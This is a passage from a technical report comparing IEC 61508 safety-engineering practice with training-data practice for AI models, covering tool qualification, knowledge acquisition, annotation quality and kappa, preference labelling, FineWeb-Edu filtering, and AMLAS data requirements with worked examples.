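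The second difficulty is that a configuration entry has a known meaning. "Zone depth: 2,000 mm" has a unit, a permitted range and an explanation in the manual. A forum thread in a pretraining corpus, such as an argument about how to clean a carburettor, makes sense to its readers, but nobody has specified how it should affect the model.

The third is that a configuration entry has a local effect. Only certain functions read the zone depth, and the engineer can predict the effect of changing it to 2,500 mm. Some entries in a track layout have wider effects, because a dozen routes may pass over the same set of points, but an engineer can list those routes.

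A training document has no such list. In the simplest form of training, the program processes a document d and changes the parameters θ according to

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_d(θ)

Here L_d is the loss on that document alone. The gradient ∇L_d(θ) contains one number for each parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. The small number η sets the size of the step. A single document can therefore slightly change a large share of the model's billions of parameters. The change also depends on the current value of θ, and so on every earlier document. The carburettor thread would change the parameters differently if it came a week later in training. Researchers can estimate what some kinds of data do to a model, but only through experiments and statistics.

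Two of the four basic tasks in Annex G could still apply to a corpus. Developers could check that they trained on the approved files and prevent later changes to those files. They could not realistically specify each item, because they have no definition of what a particular web page should contribute.

Validating all combinations is less clear-cut. A developer could fairly argue that a fixed corpus is a single combination and therefore needs only one validation. But that validation would consist of testing the finished model, and the corpus does not determine which tests are necessary. For the scanner, by contrast, the engineer could derive all six tests from the settings.

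### Training data as source code

At the far end of the grid in Annex G, the configuration language is an ordinary programming language, and configuring a system is hardly different from writing software. Training data shapes a model more than any settings file shapes a scanner, so it might be better to treat the data as source code. The training pipeline would then be the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can execute.

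This analogy is attractive because IEC 61508 has detailed rules for offline support tools, which engineers use during development rather than operation. The standard divides them into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it may miss a fault but cannot put one into the program. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program. If the analogy holds, the training program is a T3 tool, and so are the filters and the deduplication software, since their output determines what the model learns from.

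The 61508 Association's checklist gives an idea of what this would involve. For a T3 tool, developers need to:

- have documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour;
- work out how the tool could fail and take measures against those failures;
- show, from records of validation or successful use, that the tool conforms to its documentation;
- record the tool's version, parameters and scripts for each baseline, so that they can rebuild it;
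- qualify every new version before they use it.

Developers must also treat any change in how a compiler optimises code as a significant software modification. For a frontier model, a new quality filter, a different weight for computer code in the data mixture or a changed learning rate could count as such a modification, and would then require an analysis of what else it affects.

These rules will probably become more important in the third edition, whose draft adds a normative annex, Annex H, on confidence in offline tools. CENELEC's draft has a similar provision for railway developers who use AI-based development tools that rely on evolving models or datasets. They should record and manage the versions of both so that they can reproduce their results.

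The record-keeping would therefore carry over well, but the validation would not. Engineers validate a compiler by running programs whose correct results they know from the language definition. They can also rebuild an earlier release with a new version of the compiler and compare the two builds on the same tests.

Engineers can test whether a training program reads the files in the right order, computes the gradients correctly and reduces the loss, but not whether it has translated the corpus correctly, because no language definition determines which model a given corpus should produce. If bad medical advice is common in the corpus, a training program with no faults can produce a model that repeats it.

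Reviewing training data as "source code" is also a problem. A reviewer can check the 8 bar line in the pressure shutdown against R-12, and deleting that line removes the pressure comparison. The people in the carburettor thread had no requirement to satisfy, so a reviewer has none to check their text against. Deleting the thread would probably make no detectable difference, because thousands of other pages contain similar text. Coding standards also prohibit unsafe language features. Developers can filter out some kinds of harmful text in a comparable way, but they cannot tell from one page's wording how a model will behave after training on it together with everything else.

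The output of the training program is just as hard to inspect. IEC's draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which uses no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on other tools or takes place after the output has become part of the system. An engineer can compare a short piece of compiled code with its source by hand, but nobody can compare billions of parameters with a corpus that way, so verification of a trained model has to be indirect.

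### What remains of the claim

IEC 61508 has requirements for data that configures a system, so the claim that it has no counterpart for data is too broad. Many of its rules on versions, integrity and tools could also apply to any file, including a pretraining corpus. Those rules work even if nobody understands what each item in the file does.

A narrower claim is still true: IEC 61508 has no requirements designed for data from which a system *learns* its behaviour. It offers no method for specifying what a collection must contain when its individual items have no specified effects, for judging whether examples represent the situations a system will meet, or for checking labels. ISO/IEC 5338 adds a process for this work, and newer standards for machine learning in safety functions set more specific requirements. AI standards therefore do add something new, because learning from data differs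 from configuring a system with it, not because safety engineers had overlooked data.

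## Knowledge acquisition and labelling: what people supply to a model

Some of what a model learns comes from people who deliberately teach it. For example, a maintenance fitter explains how he recognises a worn clamp, an inspector labels a photograph "scratched", and a doctor lists what a good answer to a medical question must mention. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the fitter's contribution belongs to the knowledge acquisition process and the inspector's to AI data engineering. The doctor's is harder to place, although developers of frontier models now depend on much work of this kind.

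### Knowledge acquisition in an expert system

ISO/IEC 5338 takes its definition of knowledge acquisition from ISO/IEC 2382, a general vocabulary for information technology. The term means the process of locating, collecting and refining knowledge and converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process. According to a note, this normally involves a knowledge engineer, whose job is to get knowledge out of experts and into a program.

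The definition suits expert systems, programs that answer questions in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from specialists. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a well-known early example that used several hundred rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. An expert system keeps its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the software that applies them, so an engineer can change a rule without rewriting the program.

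Suppose the factory with the inspection camera also wants a program that explains why its housings get scratched. The knowledge engineer could proceed like this:

1. *Locate.* She finds a fitter who has worked on the line for twenty years, and a maintenance log.
2. *Collect.* She asks the fitter to talk her through recent cases. He tells her that scratches near the rim usually come from a worn clamp.
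3. *Refine.* She asks how he rules out the conveyor, which also scratches housings. He explains that a clamp always marks the same spot, while conveyor scratches turn up anywhere on the base.
4. *Convert.* She writes two rules:
   - IF a scratch is within 5 mm of the rim AND the previous three housings have a scratch in the same position, THEN the clamp is probably worn.
   - IF scratches appear in varying positions on the base, THEN the conveyor probably needs cleaning.

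She then runs the rules on 60 old cases from the log. Four diagnoses are wrong because someone had scratched the housings while washing them, so the fitter adds a question about washing.

An assessor could examine these rules much as they would examine requirement R-12 for the pressure shutdown, because each rule has a source, a reason and a test. This gets harder as the rules multiply, because several may apply to the same housing and point to different causes. ISO/IEC call a model that people engineer from knowledge a "heuristic model", and they warn that such models, like learned ones, can be hard to understand because their behaviour emerges indirectly. An assessor who can read every rule may therefore still be unable to predict what the system will do.

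### How it differs from knowledge management and data engineering

ISO/IEC 5338 also has a knowledge management process, adapted from the older systems standards, which is meant to let an organisation reuse what it already knows. For an AI project, this includes keeping datasets and preparation scripts available and documenting experiments so that nobody has to repeat them. For example, the camera team might try infrared lighting, find that it hides shallow dents and write this down for the next project. Such records help the factory's staff, whereas knowledge acquisition, such as getting the fitter's rule into the diagnostic program, changes what a system does.

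Knowledge engineers work with different material from data engineers. ISO/IEC 5392, *Reference architecture of knowledge engineering* (2024), compares the role of knowledge representation in knowledge engineering to that of code sets in data engineering. A data engineer might store "scratched" as code 2 in every record, whereas a knowledge engineer has to find a way to represent a statement about when and why scratches occur.

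In ISO/IEC 5338's outline of the technical work, developers of a learned model acquire and prepare data, while developers of a heuristic model acquire knowledge. The other steps before deployment are the same: setting requirements, building the model and testing it. The standard treats the split between data and knowledge as a difference of emphasis. Data is the primary input for a learned model and knowledge is the primary input for a heuristic one, but each kind of model needs both. Testing the fitter's rules required the 60 logged cases, and the camera team needs to know that the night shift uses different lamps before it can choose its photographs sensibly.

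The outline lists no knowledge acquisition for learned models, but the note to the definition describes it as an important component of machine learning. A developer of a frontier model who wanted to claim conformance would therefore have to say what the process consists of in their project or justify leaving it out.

### Facts absorbed in pretraining

A language model trained on enough repair manuals and forum threads can explain that scratches near a rim may come from a worn clamp. It has acquired knowledge in the everyday sense, and ISO/IEC 5392 gives some support for calling this "knowledge acquisition" in the technical sense too. Under that standard, knowledge acquisition is part of machine learning "both with and without human intervention". The standard also counts machine learning models as "knowledge of methods", which is part of the knowledge base along with "knowledge of contents",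 such as facts about a subject. On this broad reading, pretraining is knowledge acquisition on a very large scale.

However, nobody carried out the steps in the definition for any particular fact. No one looked for a statement about clamps, checked it with a fitter or chose a form for it. Developers choose sources and filter pages, but these choices concern documents or whole collections, and ISO/IEC 5338 already covers that work as data engineering. If ordinary training counted as knowledge acquisition, every machine learning project would do it automatically, and the separate process would add no requirements.

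ISO/IEC 5392 also includes correctability, the ability to correct errors in the stored knowledge, among the concerns of people who build or use knowledge systems. The knowledge engineer can correct a rule about clamps by editing one line, but the developers of a language model have to train it further or give it the right information when it answers, and then test whether the error is gone. Researchers have developed ways to edit individual facts in a model's parameters, but the edits do not reliably carry over to related facts. The facts a model absorbs in pretraining are thus a result of data engineering, and calling them acquired knowledge in the sense of 5338 would give an assessor nothing to check.

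### Written specifications of conduct

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for OpenAI's models. It covers, for example, whose instructions take precedence when a developer and a user disagree. Both companies revise these documents as they learn from experience.

Writing such a document is much like a knowledge engineer's work. The writers consult colleagues and outside experts, study cases in which a model behaved badly, and rewrite ambiguous passages. The companies then use the text in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and judges which of two answers fits them better. The revised answers and the judgements become training data. OpenAI has trained models to recall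 the relevant parts of its safety policies and reason about them before answering. Both methods resemble uses of knowledge that ISO/IEC 5392 describes, in which knowledge is used to supervise the learning process or becomes part of the training set.

One reason to hesitate is that much of the text consists of decisions rather than knowledge. An engineer can find out whether the fitter's rule is true by opening the machine. A rule that a developer's instruction outranks a user's is neither true nor false, because it states what the company wants, so it belongs under system requirements definition in ISO/IEC 5338. Other passages do convey knowledge, such as why an innocent person might ask about a dangerous dose of a medicine, or how a careful professional deals with an unclear request.

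The other reason is the term "knowledge-based system" in the definition. If the knowledge engineer changes 5 mm to 8 mm, the expert system applies the new limit to the next housing. Changing a sentence in a constitution has no effect on a model that has already finished training. After the next round of training, the developers have to measure whether the model's behaviour has changed, including in ways they did not intend. The text affects behaviour more directly when it is also in the model's instructions during use, but even then the model can misinterpret or fail to follow it.

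A specification of conduct therefore only partly meets the definition. The passages that convey knowledge count as acquired knowledge, and the rest are requirements. This distinction hardly matters for configuration management, because the whole document can have an owner, a version number and a record of changes. Such a document is much more familiar to a safety engineer than the pretraining corpus is.

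### Expert-written examples and rubrics

Experts also write material for post-training, mainly example answers and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers, usually with points. If an AI developer hired the fitter, he might write this rubric for the question "Why do my housings have scratches near the rim?":

- 3 points if the answer asks whether the scratches are always in the same position;
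- 2 points if it recommends inspecting the clamp;
- minus 5 points if it suggests reaching into the machine while it is running.

The first two criteria nearly match the knowledge engineer's rule. Someone found an expert, collected what he knew, had a colleague question it and put it into a form that a training program can use. A grader, usually another model, scores many answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

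This is the best match for the definition, though an imperfect one. The expert system applies its rule whenever it makes a diagnosis, but the rubric remains outside the trained model, which keeps only a tendency to answer in ways that scored well. A strict reader could therefore object that no knowledge-based system processes the rubric. It still seems reasonable to accept rubrics and expert-written examples, because the note in ISO/IEC 5338 explicitly extends knowledge acquisition to machine learning. An auditor would also most want to see these, because each criterion can include the name of the expert who proposed it and the reason for it.

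The same work can count as annotation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of task that people commonly view as annotation: labelling, such as identifying a plant in a picture; evaluation, such as scoring an essay or choosing the better of two answers; and production, such as writing a caption. The fitter's example answers would be production, and grading with his rubric would be evaluation. Standards for labelling are therefore relevant to post-training, even though their drafters were mostly thinking of photographs and short texts.

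### The labelling process in ISO/IEC 5259-4

ISO/IEC cite the growth of the labelling industry as one reason for the labelling guidance in 5259-4, the process framework for data quality. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the right answers attached, needs large amounts of labelled data, and many companies now sell labelling services and tools. The guidance is for both buyers and sellers. Its general principles include protecting the health and well-being of annotators, the people who attach the labels, which is important when the material is violent or abusive.

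The labelling process in ISO/IEC 5259-4 has eight parts. The camera team might carry them out as follows:

- *Labelling specifications.* The team writes down what counts as a scratch and what counts as a dent.
- *Participant roles.* Two inspectors label, a senior inspector settles disagreements, and the quality manager accepts the result.
- *Tools or platforms.* The inspectors see each photograph at full size and choose the label from a menu.
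- *Task establishment.* The team divides the 40,000 photographs into batches, each with pictures from both shifts.
- *Task assignment.* Each batch goes to one inspector, except for every tenth batch, which goes to both so that the team can compare their labels.
- *Process control.* The team watches for warning signs, such as an inspector who gets much faster towards the end of the day.
- *Quality checking.* The team measures how often the inspectors agree, and the senior inspector relabels a random sample.
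- *Revision.* The inspectors correct wrong labels. If an unclear instruction caused them, the team rewrites it and has the affected photographs labelled again.

The instructions deserve the most attention, because a mistake there affects every batch. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating them as verifiable requirements. The paper is about driver assistance and automated driving, where an annotator may have to decide whether to mark a pedestrian's reflection as a pedestrian. Its method begins with a "negotiation card" on which the company that needs the labels and the company that supplies them agree on six matters: the purpose of the system, the conditions it will operate in, legal and ethical limits, tools and formats, quality checks, and who controls changes to the guidelines.

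They then write each requirement as one of three types of scenario. For the camera, a *standard* scenario could be that the inspector labels a housing as scratched if it has a line longer than 3 mm. An *edge case* could be a bright line that moves when the lamp moves, which the inspector ignores because it is a reflection. An *exception* could be a blurred photograph, which the inspector reports and leaves unlabelled. Each scenario is specific enough for a second person to check whether the inspector followed it.

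Peng and colleagues compared this scheme with 18 recurring annotation errors from earlier research, including missing attributes, wrong classes and badly placed boxes around objects. They concluded that the scheme deals with root causes of all three groups of errors, which are incomplete, inaccurate and inconsistent annotation. This preliminary evaluation used one automotive case and a mapping of errors to remedies, so it gives good reason to try the scheme but doesn't measure how many errors the scheme would prevent.

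### Measuring agreement

Teams usually judge labels by having two or more people label the same items. Suppose both inspectors label 100 photographs, with these results:

| | Inspector B: sound | Inspector B: scratched | Inspector B: dented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspector A: sound** | 82 | 4 | 0 | 86 |
| **Inspector A: scratched** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| **Inspector A: dented** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
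| **Total** | 86 | 9 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 4 + 4 = 90 photographs, which sounds good. But most housings are sound, so two inspectors who chose labels at random in these proportions would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get pₑ, the team multiplies the two inspectors' shares for each label and adds the results:

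pₑ = 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.75

κ = (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.60

The inspectors have thus achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. In the table, at least one inspector chose "scratched" for 14 photographs, but both chose it for only 4 of them, so the team should probably clarify its definition of a scratch before labelling anything else.

No general rule determines whether 0.60 is good enough. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and none has a settled threshold. A safety standard could require a team to set a threshold in advance, but the team would have to justify the number based on the consequences of a wrong label.

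A more basic limitation is that people can agree and be wrong. If both inspectors mistake a shadow on the night-shift photographs for a dent, kappa goes up. Harvey and colleagues therefore argue that annotation is a form of measurement and needs separate checks for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Agreement between annotators is evidence only of reliability.

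Attempts to improve agreement between labellers can reduce validity. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that her team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because people interrupt each other in court, the team labelled whole exchanges instead of single sentences, expecting better agreement. Three references to a woman's sexual behaviour in one exchange then counted as one, although the repetition could well have influenced a jury.

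### Where wrong labels come from

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects. The interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, but they help to explain how labels go wrong. The study distinguishes five sources of trouble, which call for different remedies:

- *Error*: the annotator did not follow the instructions, perhaps because of fatigue. Feedback or retraining may help.
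- *Ambiguity*: the instructions don't settle the case. The team has to improve them.
- *Impossibility*: the item lacks the necessary information, as with a blurred photograph. The team has to process the data again or discard the item.
- *Subjectivity*: the label depends on the annotator's values or opinions, such as whether a blemish is ugly enough to matter. Clearer instructions or different categories can reduce this.
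- *Identity*: the wrong kind of annotator supplied the label, whatever it says. An AI-generated answer to a survey of human preferences is an example.

Managers can make things worse if they mistake disagreement caused by ambiguous instructions for annotator error. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors, rejected them and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would have disagreed just as much.

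A simple way to separate random mistakes from real differences of opinion is to give the same annotator the same item again some weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer was probably guessing, but if two annotators disagree and each repeats their original answer, they probably have different standards. Very few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics measured this consistency, and one of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever done it.

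Documentation is also patchy. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined data papers, which are articles written mainly to describe a dataset. Of the papers with an annotation process, about 41% mentioned no method for validating the labels, and at least 26% did not mention the annotation infrastructure. Some of these teams may have validated their labels without reporting it, but a safety assessor cannot examine a check that was not recorded.

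### Pretraining has no labelling step

None of the eight parts of the labelling process occurs in pretraining, because pretraining is self-supervised. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI to the vocabulary standard 22989, defines self-supervised machine learning as applying supervised learning algorithms to unlabelled data "by using implicit labels". An implicit label can be the input itself, part of it, or anything else that a program can easily generate from the raw data. Voting on the draft closed on 17 November 2025, and the catalogue gives March 2027 as the publication date.

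In language model pretraining, the implicit label is the next token, written xₜ in the loss function. In the sentence "Scratches near the rim usually come from a worn clamp", "clamp" is the label for the words before it. Every position has its own label, so a page of 1,000 tokens has about 1,000 labels, none of which a human annotator has to write.

These labels are always correct in the narrow sense that each is the token the author wrote next. If someone posts that rim scratches come from a worn *belt*, "belt" is the correct label for that page, even if every fitter would disagree. An inspector who compared the labels with the source text would find no errors. Two copies of the training program would also agree perfectly, so the agreement statistic would be 1 whether or not the text was true or suitable.

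In the measurement terms used by Harvey and colleagues, implicit labels are perfectly reliable, and they are a valid measure of what people have written on the web. They are a poor measure of what is true or what a model ought to say, which developers also want the model to learn. In pretraining, developers can influence the labels only by choosing the text, so checking label quality means checking which documents enter the corpus.

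### Labels that decide what enters the corpus

Explicit labels return at exactly this point, because many of the filters that select documents are themselves learned models. FineWeb-Edu is a well-documented case. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published it in 2024 as a filtered version of FineWeb, a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Its researchers worked in three steps:

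1. They had Llama 3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. They trained a much smaller and cheaper model, the classifier, to predict these ratings from the text of a page.
3. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept the pages with a score of at least 3, which left about 1.3 trillion tokens.

People wrote the rating instructions and chose the threshold, but a language model, Llama, supplied the labels. Those labels also affected pages Llama had not rated, because the classifier learned from them. If Llama systematically underrated pages written in dialect, for example, the classifier would probably learn to underrate such pages in the rest of the corpus.

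The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at the chosen threshold when the researchers tested it on pages it had not trained on. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that are acceptable with the share of acceptable pages that the classifier accepts. A page counts as acceptable here if Llama rated it at least 3. The score therefore measures how well the classifier imitates Llama. It does not measure whether Llama's ratings captured educational value or how well such filters remove unwanted documents.

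Some evidence also supported the validity of the ratings for selecting training text. Language models that the researchers trained on the filtered text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. However, the instructions favoured school-level material, so a page could receive a low score and still be very useful to an engineer.

For the purposes of ISO/IEC 5259-4, this is a manageable labelling project. A person who reads one page a minute could relabel 1,000 of the 460,000 rated pages in about 17 hours, although nobody could check all 15 trillion tokens by hand. The team could then compute kappa between Llama's ratings and the person's, look at the disagreements and revise the instructions. The same check would work for any filter that learns from labelled pages, including those meant to catch dangerous material.

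### Labels after pretraining

In post-training, labels affect the model's conduct much more directly. A common type is a preference, an annotator's choice between two answers to the same request. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

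If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the reward model learns to favour length, and so does the language model.

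The labelling process in ISO/IEC 5259-4 also works for preferences, except for its quality checks. Instructions, roles and records are as useful for preferences as they are for photographs. But two people can prefer different answers without either making a mistake, so Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for this kind of task. Several of their interviewees believed that some items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for each one for the next step, so the final dataset showed less uncertainty than its annotators had felt.

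Rubrics make part of the judgement easier to check. Two graders should nearly always agree on whether an answer recommends inspecting the clamp. The harder judgement is made in writing the rubric, where the fitter decided that recommending the inspection earns 2 points and a dangerous suggestion loses 5. When a program labels a solution by testing it, the harder judgement is whether the tests cover what the developers wanted.

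### Models as annotators

Language models now do much of the work that human annotators used to do. *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset for judging the quality of night-time photographs, documents one such procedure. Four models from different companies labelled each picture, and the team kept a label only if at least three of them agreed. Human annotators then saw the picture with these labels filled in and corrected wrongly identified distortions, wrong severity ratings and descriptions that did not match the image. A senior annotator dealt with disagreements, and a random 10% of the finished annotations went through a second audit.

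This is more checking than many datasets get, and it corresponds well to the quality checking and revision in ISO/IEC 5259-4. The vote among the models is probably its weakest part. If each of the four models answered a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, three or more would be wrong together in only about 0.4% of cases. But models trained on much the same web pages are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much higher. The human check is meant to catch these cases, though an annotator who sees a plausible answer filled in may accept it too readily. Having people label part of the sample from scratch would show whether this happens.

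Two researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had found that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, but that their errors were harder to explain. A team can ask a tired inspector what happened and give him shorter shifts, but if a model mislabels one picture in fifty for no apparent reason, the team may have to rely on statistical checks. Half of the interviewees said it is still unclear how far good practice for human annotators applies to AI.

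Some teams use AI annotators without knowing it. Two interviewees described trying to stop crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, from having a language model do the work for them. The resulting labels may look good, but if they were meant to record what people prefer, they are the wrong labels and their provenance record is false.

Constitutional AI uses model judgements openly and for a different purpose. Its written principles serve as the labelling instructions, and a model acts as the annotator, applying them to pairs of answers. Each label records which answer the model judged to fit the principles better, not which one most people would prefer. The principles are a more precise target than unexplained human preferences, but it is unclear whether the model interprets them as the people who wrote them intended. To find out, those people, or others they have trained, would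 need to judge a sample of the same pairs before seeing the model's choices, and then examine the cases where they and the model disagree.

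## Data requirements when the task is bounded

For a model with one defined task, safety engineers have found ways to check whether a collection contains the right photographs, which relabelling a sample cannot show because it checks only the labels. They derive data requirements from what the model has to do safely, collect data to meet those requirements, check the data against them and keep the evidence. The training data becomes a lifecycle artifact, much like the design documents for the pressure shutdown.

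AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a well-documented method for producing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given environment. Its main sources are the original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) and a journal version, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues' *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, the requirements for the model, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model, and its deployment.

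### From a hazard to a data requirement

The data stage begins with safety requirements that engineers have already written for the model. Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for cars that runs in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. The reasoning from hazards to data goes roughly like this:

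1. *Hazards.* The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian. It may also brake hard for something harmless, such as a traffic cone, which can be fatal too.
2. *Requirement for the whole system.* The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. *Requirements for the network.* It recognises pedestrians whenever the radar calculates less than four seconds to a collision. Within 50 metres it misses at most 7% of them, whatever their size, appearance or upright pose.
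4. *Data requirements.* The images show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle at which the camera can see an upright person, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements and linked them in a table to the network requirements they support. An assessor can use the table to look up why the dataset includes running pedestrians. Some network requirements have no matching data requirement. For example, the network has to process at least ten images a second, and its speed depends on the computer and the size of the network.

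Under AMLAS, the developers then have to justify the data requirements by explaining why data that meets the requirements would let them train a safe enough model. For SMIRK, a formal inspection provided this justification. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the data specification separately, compared their findings at a meeting, and later checked that the writers had resolved each issue. The corrected specification became a baseline.

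Many of the requirements came from earlier research on pedestrian detection, with more specific wording in place of the word "sufficient". The change was useful because a dataset can hardly fail a requirement for a "sufficient" range of angles.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

Data requirements in AMLAS have to consider four properties:

- *Relevance* is the extent to which the data matches the domain in which the model will operate. A tool that reads X-rays in British hospitals needs images from the types of machine those hospitals use.
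- *Completeness* is the extent to which the data covers a set of measurable dimensions of that domain, such as light, weather and distance.
- *Accuracy* is the extent to which the samples, and anything people add to them, represent what was really there. In the SMIRK data, the box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.
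- *Balance* is about how the samples are distributed, such as how many there are of each class or for each sex.

A dataset can be complete without being balanced. For example, a set of 9,999 daytime pictures and one nighttime picture covers both times of day but is badly balanced. The AMLAS guidance gives a medical example, a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use the model for women as well.

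The guidance also cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the same images in two ways, first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements until they settled them. With the second set of labels, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

### Collecting the data and building the argument

AMLAS uses three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the model on *development data* and test candidate models on *internal test data*. Other people then run a final test on *verification data*, and the developers must not know what is in it. Otherwise they could adjust the model until it passed on those particular samples, even if it still failed on similar ones.

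The people who collect verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so the dataset should contain more fog, low light and half-hidden signs than a normal week of driving. Paterson and colleagues therefore do not expect it to be balanced or complete.

SMIRK's data came from a simulator, so Borg and colleagues could plan it exactly. They used eight human figures and 616 scenarios for each. In 280 of these the figure crosses from the left, with every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and in another 280 it crosses from the right. In the remaining 56 it walks along the road, towards the car or away from it. This makes 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. Another 100 have simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, for which the car should not brake.

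They then divided the figures among the three datasets. The child, the construction worker and the businesswoman appear only in the verification data, and engineers from a different company led the verification test. The network therefore had to recognise a child without having seen one in training. This is a demanding test of whether it had learned what people look like in general, but it also means the development data did not include every type of pedestrian in the specification.

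Throughout this work, the developers keep a log of their decisions. If they estimate missing blood pressure readings from patients' ages, for example, they have to explain in the log why this is reasonable. They also compare each dataset with the data requirements and record any discrepancies and the reasons for accepting them. AMLAS calls this comparison "validation", but by the definitions in IEC 61508 it is verification.

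The last activity turns these records into part of the safety case. Its main claim is that the data is sufficient for developing and verifying the model, and it rests on two others:

- The data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible. The evidence is the justification report.
- The data meets those requirements. The evidence is the results for each of the four properties.

An assessor can challenge either claim. If the developers forgot a requirement, showing that the data meet all the stated requirements does not support the first claim.

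### Counting combinations

Completeness is often the hardest property to achieve, because conditions combine. Suppose the factory that makes the metal housings wants an automatic brake for a forklift truck that works in its yard. The engineers list four conditions that affect how people look to the camera:

- *Light:* day, dusk, or night under lamps
- *Weather:* dry, rain or fog
- *Distance:* under 5 metres, 5 to 15 metres, or 15 to 30 metres
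- *Posture:* walking, standing or crouching

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The engineers want at least 100 development images of each, or 8,100 in total. They collect 12,000 images and sort them by combination. For people crouching at 5 to 15 metres, they find these numbers:

| | Dry | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 412 | 131 | 38 |
| **Dusk** | 156 | 24 | 0 |
| **Night, under lamps** | 203 | 57 | 0 |

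The nine cells contain 1,021 images, more than the 900 they need in total. But five cells have too few images, including two with none, and checking only the total would not have revealed this.

The engineers need another 381 images to fill the gaps. They could photograph colleagues crouching in the yard, or add artificial fog to existing pictures and explain why it looks realistic enough. They could also ban the forklift from working in fog, which would remove the need for fog images as long as somebody enforces the ban.

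If there are n conditions with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ possible values, and each combination needs m images, the total is

N = m × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

Suppose the engineers add three types of clothing, three degrees to which boxes hide the person, four walking directions and three kinds of ground. They now have 81 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 8,748 combinations and need 874,800 images.

No general formula gives the right m for training, but the engineers can train on half the images and see how much worse the network gets. Statistics give some guidance for test images. If the network misses a person with probability p in each image, and the misses are independent, the probability of no misses in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the engineers need 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 images with no misses. Consecutive frames of the same person are not independent,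 because they are nearly identical. For a similar reason, Borg and colleagues kept all frames from one video sequence together when they split their development data into training and validation images.

The same multiplication occurs in the AMLAS guidance's example of a detector for 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The guidance states that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

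Testers commonly reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values rather than every full combination. SMIRK's system tests had 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speed, angle and car speed. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 scenarios, which they describe as covering all pairs. But six appearances and five angles make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can include at most 25 of them. In the published list, only the businesswoman walks straight towards the car. Counting the pairs automatically would have revealed this gap.

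### A dataset of traffic signs

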